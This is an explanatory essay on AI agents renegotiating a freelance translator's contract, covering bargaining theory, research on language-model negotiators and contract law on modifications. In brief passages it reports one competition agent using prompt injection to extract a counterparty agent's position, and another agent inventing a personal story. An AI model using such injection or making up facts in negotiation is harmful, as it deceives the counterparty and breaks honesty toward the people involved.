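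Outdated information can cause both mistakes. If she and the client agree by phone that payment may take 45 days and nobody tells the agent, it will keep treating a payment as late on day 31. A record that gives each clause a start and end date, as Sójka and Kowalczyk's does, helps only if somebody enters the change.

The record may even make a model less likely to notice changes. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check whether a cited document was still in force. When the models saw only the old and new texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When they also saw a record that wrongly listed the old document as current, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Labelling the record as unverified restored most of the lost catches for these three models, but it also brought back false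 alarms. The documents were internet standards, not contracts, and the record omitted half of the replacements, while a careful agent's record would probably omit fewer. Still, it seems sensible to have the agent occasionally compare the record with recent emails, and to tell it that the record may be out of date.

Data can expire before the agent uses it. *ContractBench* (2026) gave agents 33 tasks with information that was valid for a limited time and that they had to pass on unaltered. It concluded that even the leading models don't do this reliably. A $64 offer that expired on Friday is weak support for a request on Monday. Code should check an offer's expiry date before the agent mentions the offer.

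Other people may also try to mislead the agent. A client could send it a misleading market survey showing that rates have fallen, or a rival could make a generous offer it doesn't intend to honour, hoping the agent's user will demand too much in response. The agent should give more weight to signed contracts and paid invoices than to messages, and look for a second source before acting on a surprising number.

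### What the agent has to see

Monitoring one retainer can expose much of a translator's life. A bank connection that shows whether the client paid may also show the translator's rent, her medical bills and how much money she has left at the end of the month. Her mailbox contains other clients' rates and the documents they sent her to translate. If she promised any of those clients to keep their documents confidential, giving an outside provider access to her mailbox could break that promise.

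The information could also weaken her position. If the agent has access to her finances and reveals that she is short of money, the client has less reason to offer $67. A provider that runs agents for thousands of freelancers would know roughly what each of them would accept, and their clients might pay for that information. She can reduce the first risk by using separate programs for monitoring and negotiating. The negotiating program needs access to another client's $64 offer, but not to her bank balance.

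Running the model on her own computer would keep the data away from the provider. Liu and colleagues tested open models partly because law firms are wary of sending clients' documents to outside servers. The best open model scored 0.54, against 0.64 for the best commercial one. Onit's model has since beaten the commercial ones on the user's own hardware, but it needed two data-centre processors, which a freelancer with a laptop doesn't have.

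Most of the checks don't need a language model. A small program on her computer could look for a payment of $1,200 from this client by the due date and send the agent only "yes" or "no". Invoices and a calendar are enough to track extra hours and the renewal date. Full access to her email would mainly help the agent detect changes that aren't recorded as numbers, such as the client starting to send machine-translated text for her to correct. She would notice that herself right away and could forward the message.

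## How agents negotiate, and how well they do it

When the translator's agent decides the retainer is worth reopening, it has to choose what to ask for. That choice depends mostly on each side's fallback, which sets that side's reservation value, the worst terms it would still accept.

### Where two sides might settle

Suppose that before she signed the retainer, the translator could earn $50 an hour from other work, and the client could hire an equally good translator for $70. Any rate between $50 and $70 is better for both of them than no deal. She would like $69 and the client would like $51, but their fallbacks alone don't determine which rate they will settle on.

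In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from that side's fallback. For an hourly rate r, the product is

(r − 50) × (70 − r)

At $55 she gains $5 an hour and the client gains $15, so the product is 75. At $60 they each gain $10, and the product reaches its maximum of 100. The rule therefore gives $60 for these fallbacks, which is the retainer's actual rate.

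Nash proved that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The parties shouldn't pass up a deal that is better for both of them. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Changing the units in which one side measures its gains shouldn't change the deal, and neither should removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway. These conditions describe a reasonable compromise between equally skilled bargainers, so the rule is a better guide to what her agent could aim for than to what a stubborn client will sign.

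Now another client offers the translator $64. Her fallback rises from $50 to $64, her current client's stays at $70, and the product of their gains is highest at $67. Her agent used this target when deciding whether to ask for a raise.

The agent should work out her reservation value from all the terms of the rival offer. If the other client pays after 90 days, and each day of waiting takes 10 cents off the value of her hourly rate, the $64 offer is worth only $58 on her current payment terms, and she has no better alternative. The agent also has to guess the client's fallback. It will aim for $69 if it thinks a replacement would cost the client $74, but only $65 if it thinks one would cost $66.

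### Asking for more in mid-contract

The $67 target applies only if the translator could leave for the other client immediately. If neither side will end the retainer mid-contract, they keep the existing $60 rate unless they agree on a new one. Raising only the rate would benefit her at the client's expense, so the Nash rule leaves it at $60.

The notice clause gives her some leverage. With eight months left, she could give notice, work about two more months at $60 and then six at $64, averaging $63. The client would then pay $60 for two months and $70 for six, averaging $67.50. The Nash rate for the whole eight months is halfway between these averages, at $65.25. This pays the same as two months at $60 followed by six at $67, so her agent's target was too high for a raise that starts at once. Asking is still worthwhile, because a 50% chance of an extra $5.25 an hour for 160 hours is worth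 $420 and asking costs $100. With two months left, giving notice would gain her nothing, and the rival offer would matter only for the renewal.

The client might also refuse to go above $64, since matching the rival offer is enough to keep her. In a competing theory of bargaining, an outside offer matters only if it beats what she would have got anyway, and then the other side has to match it but needn't add anything. The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton compared the two theories in a laboratory experiment in 1989, and this theory predicted people's behaviour better than an equal split of the remainder. Her agent should probably ask for more than $64, but the client may stop there. It should also mention the offer only if she would really leave, because the threat is a bluff if she has enough free hours to work for both clients.

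A trade can work without any threat. Suppose the client wants documents back in two days instead of four. The faster schedule would cost the translator $2 an hour in disruption and is worth $5 an hour to the client. If the rate rises by x, she gains x − 2 and the client gains 5 − x. The product of the gains is highest when x is $3.50. At the resulting rate of $63.50 an hour, each side gains $1.50 an hour, or $240 over eight months.

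Negotiation researchers call this kind of swap logrolling. They call a negotiation integrative if such swaps can make both sides better off, and distributive if the parties are only dividing a fixed amount, as when they argue about price alone. To find the swap, her agent needs to know how hard it would be for her to work faster, which it can learn from her, and how much the client values speed, which it has to ask the client.

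### Concession strategies, and how language models differ

Negotiators usually open with more than they expect to get and then give ground. Before language models, researchers commonly programmed agents to do this by formula. A standard one, from work by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings in the late 1990s, is

offer in round t = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/β)

where T is the last round and β sets how soon the agent gives ground. Say the translator's agent opens at $70, has a limit of $64 and allows ten rounds. With β = 1 it comes down in equal steps and asks for $67 in round five. With β = 0.2 it is still asking for $69.81 in round five and makes most of its concessions just before the deadline. Researchers call this a Boulware strategy, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to move. With β = 5 it has already fallen to $64.78.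 Other strategies copy the counterparty, for example by coming down a dollar whenever the client comes up a dollar.

An agent that follows a formula never goes below $64, and its designer can test it on every possible sequence of offers. But a client who recognises the pattern can wait for round ten. The formula also can't handle an offer like "we can't pay more, but we could guarantee your hours" unless the designer has included hours.

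A language model writes each message from its instructions and the conversation so far, rather than following a fixed schedule of concessions, so it can respond to an unexpected proposal, ask for a reason or give one. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one agent asked around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bike needed and offered $55, and the two split the difference at $65, as human hagglers do.

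The disadvantage is that nobody can list in advance what a language model will do. Tone or an irrelevant detail may change the price it offers or accepts, and it may answer the same offer differently the next day. It may also make things up. One of Anthropic's agents, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. The company suspects that the model was playing the role of a human instead of acting as an AI agent. That invention was harmless, but an agent that invented a rival offer of $64 would be lying to the client in the translator's name.

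### Letting ordinary code set the price

A designer can let the language model handle the conversation and have ordinary code set the price. Cognizant, an IT services company, built an arbiter this way. It applies fixed rules, and the code's price is binding.

For the retainer, an arbiter of this kind could take each side's limit in secret and set the rate halfway between the two limits. If the translator's agent enters $64 and the client enters $70, the rate is $67. If the client's limit is below hers, there is no deal. Flattery and pressure can't change the result, and either side can check the calculation afterwards.

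The parties can still lie to the program. If the translator's agent enters $68 and the client honestly enters $70, the translator gets $69 instead of $67. If the client enters $66 and the translator honestly enters $64, the rate is $65. If both exaggerate, entering $68 and $66, they get no deal, even though any rate between $64 and $70 would have suited both. Changing the rule can't fully solve this. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when each side's limit is private and a worthwhile deal isn't certain to exist, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless an outsider puts in money.

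Both sides must also consent to an arbiter before they start, and it can price only what they have expressed as numbers. The two agents would have to come up with the idea of faster delivery and agree what "faster" means before an arbiter could settle the rate for it.

### Warm and dominant agents

The largest test of negotiating instructions is a competition modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a game about cooperation. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents negotiated over the price of a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. Each agent faced all the others, for a total of about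 120,000 negotiations. Later reports give higher counts, such as Liang and Xu's figures of 182,812 negotiations and 286 people writing instructions.

The organisers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several terms to trade, they also earned more points for themselves and created more total value. But when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and their advantage in creating value disappeared. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but those deals created less total value.

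Colliander, citing a press release from MIT Sloan, where the researchers did the work, reports that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. That omits half of the finding, since warm agents did better by avoiding failure and got worse terms when they succeeded. Whether warmth pays depends on what failure costs. If a warm agent wins a $3 raise 80% of the time, the raise is worth $2.40 on average. A dominant agent that wins $4 half the time gets $2. But if the dominant agent succeeds 70% of the time, it gets $2.80 and is the better choice. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

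A failed negotiation is also worse for a tenant than for the translator, because the tenant has to find another apartment, while the translator keeps working at $60. She could therefore risk using a firmer agent than the competition suggests. But she has to work with the client afterwards, and the client can give notice. The competition consisted of single encounters, and Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether warmth matters more or less when the same parties meet again.

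People chose how warm to make their instructions, and the warmer instructions may also have been better in other ways. The statistical analysis compared only warmth and dominance, with no other controls. Most of the ratings of how pleasant an agent was to deal with came from other agents. In a side experiment, 259 people negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, and their ratings correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). A human client therefore seems likely to prefer the warm agent too, but might feel differently on learning that the warmth came from software.

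The agent with the best combined results prepared before its first message, as its instructions required. It ranked its goals, set a price range and a walk-away point, considered what the other side might want, and compared several strategies. It hid these notes from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, text planted to make the other agent reveal its position, and ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left.

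A person might prepare this carefully when buying a house, but not when negotiating a $3 raise. The translator's agent can do it every time at almost no cost, if its notes contain the right numbers about her.

### Private information and delay

The client knows how much work the retainer will bring, but the translator doesn't. A client that expects 30 hours a month can say that business is slow and offer a lower rate. Liang and Xu studied a similar problem in a supply chain. The buyer agent knew whether demand for a product would be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The seller agent knew only that the two were equally likely. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and earned nothing if they failed. The researchers told the agents the costs, prices and probabilities, but not how to bargain.

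The seller can find out through a method from theory called screening, which means offering a choice of terms that different buyers will answer differently. The translator's agent could let the client choose between $67 an hour with no minimum and $64 an hour with 25 hours a month guaranteed. A client that expects 30 hours would save $90 a month by taking the guarantee. A client that expects 15 would turn it down, because it would pay $1,600 a month with the guarantee and $1,005 without it. The translator learns from the choice what the client expects, whatever the client says about business.

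Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared the results with what perfectly rational bargainers would do. In the main experiment, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available value. The best models captured 98.9% and the weakest group 91.0%. GPT-4o-mini, the model in Vaccaro's competition, came last with 84.6%. Some of the competition's failures might therefore not occur with a newer model.

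However, the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average when rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The strongest models took the longest because they kept rejecting offers to look for better ones. In the experiment, each round reduced the value of a deal by between 10% and 60%, depending on the side and the condition, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the value available. These reductions are a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds and costs almost nothing. A round costs more if the client is a person who answers once a week. The translator loses $7 for each hour she works while waiting for a raise to $67, so a month of haggling costs her $140.

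In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. A few lines of code could have calculated the profit and blocked those deals. Liang and Xu also cite an experiment by Chen and Huang in which language models selling to human buyers behaved stably only when the researchers set a minimum profit. Even with a strong model, the code that checks offers against the translator's mandate should probably also check them against her reservation value.

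The split between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company had made the models. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the value with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When the companies' best models faced each other, Google's kept 48% as a seller and Qwen kept 27%. The translator is the seller in her retainer, so if those shares applied to the $6 between her rival offer and the client's limit, she would earn about $1.26 an hour more with Google's model than with Qwen. Qwen's best model was good at finding valuable deals but poor at keeping the proceeds, a weakness she couldn't have seen from a high score on general tests. These shares will probably change as the companies release new models, but her provider could run the same kind of test on each one.

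Both the agents' words and their numbers affected the outcome. When the agents could exchange only figures, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while results for some of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour. A model chosen for how it negotiates in chat could therefore get a different result on a procurement form that accepts only numbers.

### Pretending to be patient

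The strongest influence on who got what was patience. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational bargainers who take turns making offers would divide a sum that shrinks as they wait. If each round multiplies what a deal is worth to the proposer by δ₁ and to the other side by δ₂, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If δ is 0.9 for both sides, the side that makes the first offer gets 53%. If the translator makes the first offer and her δ is 0.7 while the client's is still 0.9, she gets only 27%, because a person who needs the money soon has to accept less. As both sides become very patient, the first side's share approaches one half, which is the Nash result.

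Liang and Xu gave each agent figures for both sides' patience. Among the factors the experiment varied, these figures explained 90% of the differences in how the agents divided the value. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can give her agent a different figure from her own. A translator whose rent is due on Friday could have her agent bargain as if she could wait until spring. The best setting depended on the agent's role and the model, and it wasn't always the most patient one.

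She would find this advantage harder to use outside the experiment, where nobody tells the client how patient she is. Her agent has to show her patience by waiting, which costs her money if the client takes a week to reply. The client can also instruct its own agent to be patient. If both sides do so, they may take longer to reach the deal they would have reached anyway.

### Agents trading real belongings

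The participants in these experiments had nothing of their own at stake, whereas the employees in Project Deal were trading their own belongings. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once without telling the employees how they differed. In two, including the one whose trades were actually carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare the results that a strong agent and a weak one got for the same person's belongings.

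People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained either side roughly an eighth of the price. Some gaps were much larger, as when Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same ruby for $35, after opening at $40 and letting the buyer talk it down. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was also better at finding good buyers.

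Instructions about negotiating style made no clear difference. One employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic allowed for that. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

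Anthropic followed this in September 2026 with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Each person also ranked ten books so the company could check how well the agent knew their tastes. The agent ordered pairs of these books the way its user had 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat. It also found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

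There were 201 participants, according to Colliander. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved the result by roughly 0.12, about six times as much. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't rest on a single run.

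These results seem to conflict with Vaccaro's competition, in which different instructions to the same model produced very different outcomes. The economists Imas, Lee and Misra also found that how people instructed an agent affected how well it did, a finding that Anthropic concedes is in some tension with Project Deal. The kind of instruction probably explains the difference. Telling an agent to be ruthless changes its manner, whereas the competition's best instructions made the agent carry out an analysis, and Liang and Xu's patience figures changed what it was trying to maximize. If so, the translator will gain little by telling her agent to be tough and much more by giving it her real limits and a reason the client might say yes.

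Both Anthropic experiments tested one-off trades between colleagues, not changes to a running contract. In Project Deal, an agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which is an easy mistake to correct.

### When one side has the better agent

If a stronger model gets better terms, the person with the weaker one gets worse terms and may not know it. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus, the stronger model, averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

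Anthropic also asked 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other to rank the results, without telling them which was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus's for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether people notice which agent did better. It is hard to see how they would, because someone who sells a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

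The translator will be in the same position. If her agent comes back with $62, she will see that she got $2 more than before without doing any work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. She can tell how much effort she saved, but she can't judge the quality of the decisions without knowing how much the client was willing to pay. A provider could therefore save money by using a cheap model and lose few customers.

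Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition and now teaches at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, according to Colliander. She added that the gap in bargaining power could grow instead if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

How much an agent helps the translator depends on what it is compared with. Until now she has had no representation, and negotiating for herself would have taken working time worth as much as the raise. Even a mediocre agent that gets her $62 leaves her better off than not negotiating. A large client already has trained buyers, so software adds less to its skill. On this comparison, agents narrow the gap between the two sides. But agents also make it practical for the client to reopen her contract. It used to leave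 a $14,400 retainer alone because its buyers had bigger suppliers to deal with. If its agent starts asking every freelancer for a 5% cut, she needs a good agent just to keep her $60.

The translator could probably afford a leading model, since one renegotiation involves only a few pages of text, but it would be harder for her to match the client's experience. A company with 500 freelancers can see which offers they accept and adjust its agent accordingly. If many freelancers use the same popular agent, the company could also subscribe to that agent and practise against it to learn when it gives in. The translator has one retainer and perhaps one negotiation a year. Her agent's provider could pool what its users learn, but it would have to do so without revealing to clients how little each user would accept.

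Liang and Xu's results suggest that buying the best model doesn't guarantee the best deal. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got the larger share, as in Project Deal, but in comparisons across companies, a top model could still be a weak seller. A rich client might pay for the wrong agent, although it can also afford to test several.

Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have looked at the rules for human representatives. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a customer, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need some equivalent certification. A useful test for the translator would have each agent play the freelancer in thousands of simulated retainer renegotiations against several opponents. The published results would show the share of the available gain that each agent kept.

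She can get a rough idea of how well her agent negotiated without waiting for a regulator. Before the negotiation, the agent could record the range in which it thinks a deal is possible, and afterwards report where in that range the deal fell. She learns much more from "You got $65, and I estimated that the client would go to $70" than from "I got you a raise." A weak agent might estimate the range badly, so she could have a different company's model read the correspondence and make its own estimate. The second model should see only what was known before the deal, or it may conclude that $65 was the most the client would pay.

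## Turning revised terms into a binding contract

Suppose the two agents settle on the swap described earlier, in which the translator returns documents in two days instead of four and the client pays $63.50 an hour instead of $60. So far the agents have only exchanged messages, and the client's finance department might still refuse to pay more than $60. According to *How enforceable are no oral variation clauses* (2018), a note from the English law firm Bevan Brittan, both parties have to agree to a change to a contract, and each side normally has to give something in return for what it gets, which is called consideration. The contract may also require the change to take a particular form, such as a signed document.

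### Something in return

The swap includes consideration because the client pays more and gets its documents sooner. But if the client promises $65 an hour for exactly the work the translator already owes, the raise lacks consideration because she gives nothing new for the extra $5. Under the common law's pre-existing duty rule, the client could go back to $60.

In *Self-Driving Contracts*, Casey and Niblett (2017) cite a well-known American case from 1902. Sailors had agreed to sail from San Francisco to Alaska, catch and can salmon there, and sail back. At the cannery they refused to go on unless their employer paid them more, and the employer agreed. The court wouldn't enforce the new agreement. Refusing to enforce such agreements protects people who say yes because they have no real choice, but it also helps a client who freely offered a raise and later regretted it.

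The translator's agent can usually avoid the problem by offering a new promise from her in return. A small one, such as sending invoices in the client's preferred format, may be enough, because courts rarely ask whether an exchange is equal.

Under Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a change to a contract doesn't need consideration but must be made in good faith. According to the *Official Comments to Article 2* by ALI and NCCUSL, the two bodies behind the code, a party can't extort a change without a legitimate commercial reason, and a token payment in return doesn't cure the bad faith. A market shift that turns the deal into a loss may be a legitimate reason, even if it wouldn't excuse the party from performing.

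The retainer is for services, so section 2-209 doesn't cover it. Some American courts enforce a change to a service contract without consideration if it is fair and responds to something the parties hadn't anticipated. New York enforces such a change if it is in writing and signed. French and German law don't generally require consideration. Wherever the translator works, her agent should keep evidence of why it asked for more, such as the $64 offer, and shouldn't threaten to stop halfway through a job.

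### Clauses that forbid informal changes

Many contracts let the parties change them only in writing. In the leading English case, MWB granted Rock Advertising a 12-month licence for office space in central London. The licence required both sides to agree any change in writing and sign it. By February 2012 Rock owed more than £12,000, and its director proposed spreading the debt over the remaining months. The trial judge found that MWB's credit controller had agreed to this by phone. Her boss rejected the plan, and MWB locked Rock out and sued for the money.

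In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), all five judges held that a change agreed by phone didn't bind MWB, because the contract forbade informal changes. The Court of Appeal had followed the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919 that people who make a contract can unmake it, including any clause that forbids informal changes. Jonathan Sumption, writing for four of the five judges, answered that every contract restricts what the parties can do later, and that they may choose this restriction too. He reasoned that parties who agree a change by phone have probably forgotten the clause rather than decided to drop it. The fifth judge, Michael Briggs, would have let parties drop the clause orally, but only if they did so expressly or the circumstances strictly required that conclusion.

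According to Sumption, businesses want such clauses because the clauses make it harder to undermine a written contract with claims about a conversation, prevent disputes about exactly what the parties agreed, and help companies control which employees can agree to changes. The last reason also applies to AI agents. The credit controller appeared to have authority, much as the translator's agent did when it accepted $50 an hour. If the retainer had required the translator's own signature for any change, that email probably wouldn't have cut her rate, and she wouldn't have had to prove what the client knew about her agent's limits. But the same clause would also block a raise that the client's agent granted in a chat and nobody signed.

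She could then work faster for months at a rate she can't enforce. English courts can sometimes stop a party from relying on the clause, under a doctrine called estoppel. The UK Supreme Court said this requires at least clear words or conduct showing that the change was valid despite the missing formality, and something more than the informal promise. A client who has paid several invoices at $63.50 would find it harder to object than one who has only sent a friendly message.

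For service contracts, many courts in the United States still follow Cardozo's view that the parties can change a contract informally even if it has a clause requiring changes to be in writing. Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code enforces these clauses for sales of goods, but a failed informal change can still count as a waiver, meaning that one side has given up its right to insist on the original term. That side can restore the term for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless this would be unjust because the other side has relied on the waiver.

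The UK Supreme Court left open whether MWB had received anything in return for waiting longer for its money. The Court of Appeal accepted an expected commercial advantage as consideration in 1989, but the House of Lords had refused to do so in 1884 when a creditor agreed to take less than it was owed. So an English client who raises the translator's rate to keep her has probably made a binding promise. If the translator agrees to take $50 an hour for work she has already done at $60, her promise may not be binding.

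### Do agents' messages count as signed writing?

American legislatures have been updating the wording of section 2-209. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025) shows that New York's version referred to a "signed writing" until June 2026 and now adds "or other signed record". The Maine Legislature's *Modification, rescission and waiver* has the same addition from July 2025. Electronic messages already counted as writing for most purposes under E-SIGN and UETA, the US laws on electronic contracts described earlier.

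Whether an agent has signed is less obvious. UETA's definition of an electronic signature includes a process that a person adopts with the intention of signing. A translator who sets up her agent to sign amendments with a key would seem to meet that definition, even if she is asleep when it signs. An English county court took a similar view in 2019, when it treated a solicitor's name in an automatic email footer as his signature on a contract for land. Somebody had deliberately set up the footer beforehand.

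A long log in which one agent writes "what about $64?" and the other eventually replies "OK" is a weaker case. The log is a record, but a court would have to work out which proposals ended up in the deal, and a clause like MWB's requires the parties to set out the change and sign it. The agents should therefore finish by producing and signing one document that contains every changed term.

The retainer should also say who may sign. It could let the agents sign changes to the rate, payment and hours, and require the translator and a named manager to sign anything else. An entire agreement clause, which says that the signed document contains all the terms, also helps. The UK Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's explanation that such a clause stops a party from "threshing through the undergrowth" of a negotiation for some chance remark. Two agents that exchange hundreds of messages leave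 many more remarks to search through than two people on the phone.

### A new amendment each time, or a formula

*Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz, 2017) distinguishes between contracts in which an algorithm chooses terms before the parties agree and contracts in which it fills a gap afterwards. The translator and her client have a similar choice. Their agents can negotiate a new amendment whenever the going rate changes, or the parties can sign one framework contract with a formula that adjusts the rate.

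Suppose the parties tie the rate to an index of translation prices that stands at 100 when they sign. Each quarter the new rate is $60 × index ÷ 100, but it can't change by more than 3% in a quarter or go below $55 or above $68.

| Quarter | Index | Formula gives | Rate after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | 102 | $61.20 | $61.20 |
| 3 | 108 | $64.80 | $63.04 |
| 4 | 105 | $63.00 | $63.00 |

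At 60 hours a quarter, she earns about $434 more over the year than at a fixed $60, without asking for anything. Separate amendments for the second- and third-quarter raises would have taken about $200 worth of time and goodwill by the earlier estimate, and the client could have refused both. The formula also avoids problems with consideration and signatures, because both sides accepted the later changes when they signed. UNCITRAL's guide to its model law gives a similar example, in which software sets an amount under an existing sales contract and the message has legal effect even though no human reviewed it.

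Small differences in wording can be expensive. If the formula applied each quarter's percentage change to the current rate, the rate in the last quarter would be $61.29 instead of $63, because the 3% limit would reduce the rise but not the fall. Her agent should test any proposed formula on prices that go up and then down before it recommends signing.

A formula can also go wrong if its index covers other languages or the publisher discontinues it. Casey and Niblett cite the scandals over Libor, an interest rate that many financial contracts relied on, and over published drug prices. They say the main concern should be whether anyone can manipulate the outside source. An index that the client calculates would therefore be a poor choice.

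The parties also cannot use the formula to trade a higher rate for faster delivery. The retainer would probably work best with a formula for ordinary price changes and signed amendments for everything else.

### Self-driving contracts

Casey and Niblett extend the formula much further in what they call a self-driving contract. The parties agree only on a broad objective, and software turns it into specific instructions when performance is due, using information that became available after signing. One early form is car insurance that adjusts the premium using data from a device in the car. No fully self-driving contract existed when they wrote in 2017, but they expected that to change soon.

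In Casey and Niblett's main example, a manufacturer can make desks for $500 each and a supplier can resell them for $1,000, so an equal split of the gain gives a price of $750. If the manufacturer's cost rises to $800, the software raises the price to $900, and each side still gets half of the smaller gain. If the cost goes above $1,000, the software cancels production and has the manufacturer compensate the supplier. Casey and Niblett argue that because the two sides don't need to renegotiate, it is safer for them to invest in the relationship. Neither can wait until the other has spent money and then demand better terms.

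The Nash rule splits the gain from the retainer in the same way, so a self-driving retainer would automatically raise the translator's rate to $67 when she gets the $64 offer. But the software has to know both sides' fallbacks, and each side would gain by misreporting its own, as with the arbiter described earlier. Casey and Niblett suggest that an outside company could run the software and keep the data confidential. That wouldn't make the data accurate, because only the translator knows what she would accept, and no device can measure it the way one can measure how somebody drives.

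Casey and Niblett also stress that the parties commit themselves in advance. They compare the contract to a set of sealed envelopes, one for each possible event, with the answers already inside. That comparison fits a formula but not a language model that may answer the same question differently next week, or that its provider may replace with a newer one. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that software that learns may treat similar cases differently over time. If the translator and her client want a model to fill gaps, they should at least name the exact version and try it on some sample cases before they sign.

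Courts may also find such a contract too vague. In a New York case from 1916, an architect had promised a draftsman "a fair share of the profits", and the court refused to enforce the promise because it had no way to calculate the share. Casey and Niblett argue that "fair share" is no longer vague once the parties have agreed on software to calculate it, just as a contract without a price can work if it refers to an arbitrator or an index. Scholz found that contract law had no coherent approach to terms of this kind. Even Casey and Niblett concede that broad objectives "almost certainly do not suffice" under current law. The translator is much safer with a retainer that specifies the index, the dates and the limits than with one that only requires her rate to be fair.

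### When one side can change the terms alone

A client might prefer a simpler framework that lets it change the rate itself with 30 days' notice. Since the translator has to give 60 days' notice to leave, she would have to work for about a month at the new rate even if she resigned at once. A cut to $50 would cost her $200. She should insist that the client give at least as much notice of a change as she must give to leave.

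Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term in a consumer contract may be unfair if it lets the business change the contract without a valid reason that the contract specifies. The directive allows price indexation if the contract explicitly describes the method. It also lets a business change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. In a 2013 case about gas prices, the EU's Court of Justice added that consumers must be able to use this right in practice. Telecoms companies in the EU generally have to give customers a month's notice of new terms and let them leave free of charge, unless the change is harmless to them.

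These rules protect the translator when she buys a phone plan for her home, but not when she signs the retainer, because she signs it as a business. However, since 2020 the EU has required platforms that connect businesses with consumers, such as online marketplaces, to give the businesses at least 15 days' notice of most changes to the platform's terms and to let them leave.

In 2007 an American appeals court held that a phone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website, because customers don't have to keep checking whether a contract has changed. An agent that checks the website every night might weaken the customer's defence, because the company could argue that the customer's software had detected the new terms. The agent should therefore report such a change immediately, so that the customer can object or leave.

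### When circumstances change drastically

English and American law rarely help someone whose contract has merely become a bad deal. Courts can release the parties when an event defeats the contract's purpose. In 1903, for example, an English court released a man who had rented rooms to watch Edward VII's coronation parade, which was cancelled because the king was ill. But courts don't generally make anyone renegotiate.

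The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of rules that parties to international contracts can adopt, let one side ask to renegotiate when an event fundamentally alters the balance of the contract by raising that side's costs or reducing the value of what it receives. The event must be outside that side's control, and it must be one that the side couldn't reasonably have taken into account and whose risk it didn't accept. The side must ask without undue delay and give reasons, and it can't stop performing just because it has asked. If the talks fail, either side can go to court, which can end the contract or adapt it.

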